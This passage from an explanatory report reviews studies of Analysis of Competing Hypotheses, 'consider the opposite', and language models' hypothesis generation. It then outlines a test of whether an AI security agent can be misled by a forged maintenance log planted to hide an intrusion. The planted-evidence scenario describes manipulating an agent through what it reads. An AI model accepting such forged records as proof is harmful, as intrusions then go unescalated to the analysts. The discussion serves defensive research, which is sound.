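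Supporters of ACH could also reply that the analysts hadn't applied the method properly after half a day of training. Dhami and colleagues respond that intelligence organisations also depart from the official steps, and that ACH should have worked better on their tidy task than on real cases. This answer is only partly convincing, because the task left out two problems that ACH is supposed to help with. The analysts received all four hypotheses, so ACH could not help them think of more. The scenario also said that the captured man had taken a truth serum and that his information was accurate, so nobody had to consider deception. The trial is good evidence that ACH doesn't improve calculations from reliable evidence, but it didn't test whether listing forgery as a hypothesis would help against planted evidence.

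A simpler technique is to consider the opposite. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who told people to imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. This made them less likely to discount evidence that conflicted with their views. An investigator who finds a maintenance log that supports an innocent explanation could ask whether they would have trusted it if it had suggested an intrusion. If they would have checked who could edit the log in that case, they should check now too.

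### Whether models produce better hypotheses

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 models propose explanations before anyone knows the answer. They removed the conclusions from 988 finished documents, including research papers, accident reports and companies' accounts of computer failures. For server errors with incomplete logs, for example, a good answer would propose several causes that an engineer could check, such as a memory leak. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its judgments into ratings. Experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the models in almost the same order.

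Each model answered both directly and with access to 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, structured brainstorming and chronology analysis. With access, it could choose which techniques to use and pass the results from one to the next. The effect of the techniques ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. By comparison, the newer Kimi K2.6 scored almost 300 points higher than K2.5 when both answered directly. Across all the models, the effect was almost unrelated to how strong a model was without the techniques.

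The models that answered directly had thinking switched on, so this also compares the techniques with plain reasoning. A strong reasoning model may already consider alternatives, in which case a fixed procedure adds little and may do some harm. Zhong and colleagues observed that the techniques sometimes narrowed the set of candidate explanations, although ACH is meant to widen it. The models chose their own techniques, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH.

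The ratings also don't show how often a list contained the true cause. For computer failures, the judge rated the lists of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 above a list drawn from reports that the companies' engineers wrote after the failures. A list can therefore score well because it is varied and well argued. Some of these reports may also have been in the models' training data, since the researchers didn't limit the reports by date.

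In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025), the right answer was known. The puzzles described invented categories of creatures, hid some of the facts, and asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, to propose the hidden facts from observations. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. The researchers scored each answer for simplicity:

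quality = average uses of each proposed hypothesis / average uses of each hypothesis in the simplest answer

A "use" is one step in explaining an observation. An answer that doesn't explain all the observations scores 0. In the paper's example, the simplest answer has three hypotheses and nine uses, an average of three uses per hypothesis. A clumsier answer replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate hypotheses for rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary rule about cats. Its five hypotheses have ten uses, an average of two, so its score is 2/3, or 0.67.

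All the models got more than 80% of the simplest puzzles right, but their accuracy fell as the puzzles became more complex. They often gave answers that explained every observation but were not the simplest. Methods that usually improve reasoning, including worked examples and training with checkable rewards, helped only moderately.

A preference for simple explanations would not protect an investigator from planted evidence. One maintenance job explains the login, the record and the staff message, while the true story requires both a break-in and a forgery. A model that counted assumptions would choose maintenance. It should instead estimate how often intruders forge records, because if they usually do, adding a forgery to the break-in makes that explanation only slightly less likely.

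### Whether alternatives improve a model's verdict

Neither of the two studies of models' hypotheses included planted evidence or tested whether better hypotheses lead to better verdicts. The closest evidence on verdicts comes from systems that use a separate model call to consider alternatives.

In the medical system of Feng and colleagues, removing the separate reviewer lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points. This is probably the best available estimate of how much comparing a diagnosis with its competitors helped. The models already had a list of ten possible diagnoses, so the gain came from weighing them better or waiting longer to answer, rather than from listing more explanations. Thinking mode alone, by contrast, made early answers more common.

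Tsegai and colleagues' security system also did better with a separate challenger than with a model reviewing its own verdict, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the challenger may not account for most of the improvement. Debate may not help if everyone reads the same misleading evidence, as the judge did in Hu and colleagues' rumour experiment.

| Possible gain | Trials with people | Tests on models |
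|---|---|---|
| More or better hypotheses | Not shown; the British task supplied all the hypotheses | Better for some models and worse for others |
| Better weighing | Shown in part; ACH users paid more attention to diagnostic evidence but less to base rates | Probable in the medical system, though not separated from waiting |
| Better final verdict | Not shown for ACH | Shown for systems with a separate reviewer or challenger, not for an ACH prompt alone |

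These studies therefore did not test whether ACH or an instruction to consider the opposite would stop a model from accepting a forged log entry. A direct test would give the same agent the same forged record with an ordinary prompt, with an instruction to list alternatives, and with a separate reviewer. Researchers would record whether the agent listed a forger as a possibility, whether it still treated the record as proof of innocence, and whether its verdict was right. They could then tell an agent that never thought of forgery from one that listed it and dismissed it without checking.

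The test would also need cases in which the maintenance record is genuine. In the earlier example, 820 of 1,000 alerts came with a record, and 720 of those were harmless. If an agent always listed forgery as a possible explanation, and escalated every case in which it could not rule forgery out from the server's own logs, it would send all 820 to the analysts. It would catch the 100 intrusions, but the analysts would also have to clear the 720 harmless alerts, unless the agent could check the ticketing system first.
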